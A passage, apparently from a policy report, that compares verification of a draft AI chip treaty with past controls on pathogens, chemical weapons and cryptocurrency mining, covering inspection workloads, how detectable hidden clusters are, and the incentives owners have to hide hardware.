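| US pathogens | 230 facilities in 2024 | Very easy | Moderate, mostly research | Strong: domestic law, FBI checks | Good control of registered sites; at least 100 stray finds |
| Mining machines | Hundreds of thousands of machines in Iran | Fairly easy in small groups | High | Police and utilities, some of them corrupt | Most mining in Iran unlicensed; partial control in Kazakhstan |
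| AI chips | A few very large owners, perhaps 5,000–21,000 small clusters | Hard for large sites, easy for small ones | Very high | Depends on the host country | Not yet tried |

An authority can name all the largest owners of AI chips and visit them regularly, as it can with holders of Schedule 1 chemicals. Small clusters are far more numerous than registered pathogen laboratories. At the American programme's inspection rate, 5,000 to 21,000 clusters would need about 4,300 to 18,000 visits a year, whereas the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. A first census looks much more manageable, since American officials were prepared to contact 190,000 facilities to find a few hundred with dangerous pathogens.

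Hardware can use a lot of power and still go undetected. If the Iranian estimate is right, unlicensed miners were using enough electricity for about 900,000 H100s and their servers. But the miners could scatter their machines without losing any output, because each one works independently. Scattering chips that train a model together wastes much of their computing power. Iran's experience is therefore evidence that clusters of 16 or 100 H100s could also be hard to find, but it is much weaker evidence about sites with 10,000.

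Enforcement is easier for AI chips because they are more expensive than mining machines. A mining machine typically costs a few thousand dollars and a new H100 about $25,000, so the owner of 100 hidden H100s would risk losing $2.5 million of equipment. Owners with that much at stake may be more willing to register, as long as they can still use the chips afterwards.

The most worrying similarity between AI accelerators and cryptocurrency mining machines is that owners can still make money from them. Most laboratories gave up smallpox virus because they no longer needed it, while an H100 that rents for $2 an hour can earn about $17,500 a year. But the incentive to hide hardware depends on how much more an owner can earn by hiding it than by complying. Iran made licensed mining much less profitable than secret mining. Under a confinement rule, owners with permitted work could continue it at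 a licensed site, and subsidised hosting would further reduce the reward for hiding. This would not persuade someone who wanted to train a forbidden model to comply, since no licensed site would allow it.

### Where the comparisons fail

One vial of smallpox virus can start an epidemic, and anyone with the right equipment can grow more from it. Chips can't multiply, and a forgotten server with eight H100s would need about four years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An AI agreement could therefore withstand the loss of a few servers much more easily than smallpox controls could withstand a vial in the wrong hands. The smallpox campaign also had a clear end point, after which the virus had hardly any ordinary use, whereas AI chips will have ordinary uses for as long as they work.

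Chemical inspectors can test a sample for sarin, but AI inspectors have no equivalent test because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day. The OPCW's good record at declared sites is therefore better evidence that inspectors could count chips than that they could verify what the chips compute. Its experience in Syria applies more directly, since a government can omit a data center from a list just as it can omit a weapons store.

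The pathogen programme operates within one country, where the FBI can investigate suspects and courts can punish them. An international inspector would have neither power. On the other hand, Morse notes that someone with microbiological training might isolate many of the listed agents from nature. Making an H100 requires an advanced chip factory, so controlling new supply is much more useful for AI chips than for pathogens.

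Kazakhstan and Iran restricted cryptocurrency mining mainly to protect their power grids and collect revenue, so recovering some electricity helped even if most miners escaped. The draft AI treaty, however, could fail because of one hidden cluster. Miners also gave themselves away by using electricity that was subsidised, stolen or reserved for others, whereas a secret AI project could pay the full price and pass as an ordinary business. Researchers know roughly how much bitcoin mining they have to locate because anyone can estimate the world total from the rate at which the network solves its puzzles, but AI training leaves no such public record.
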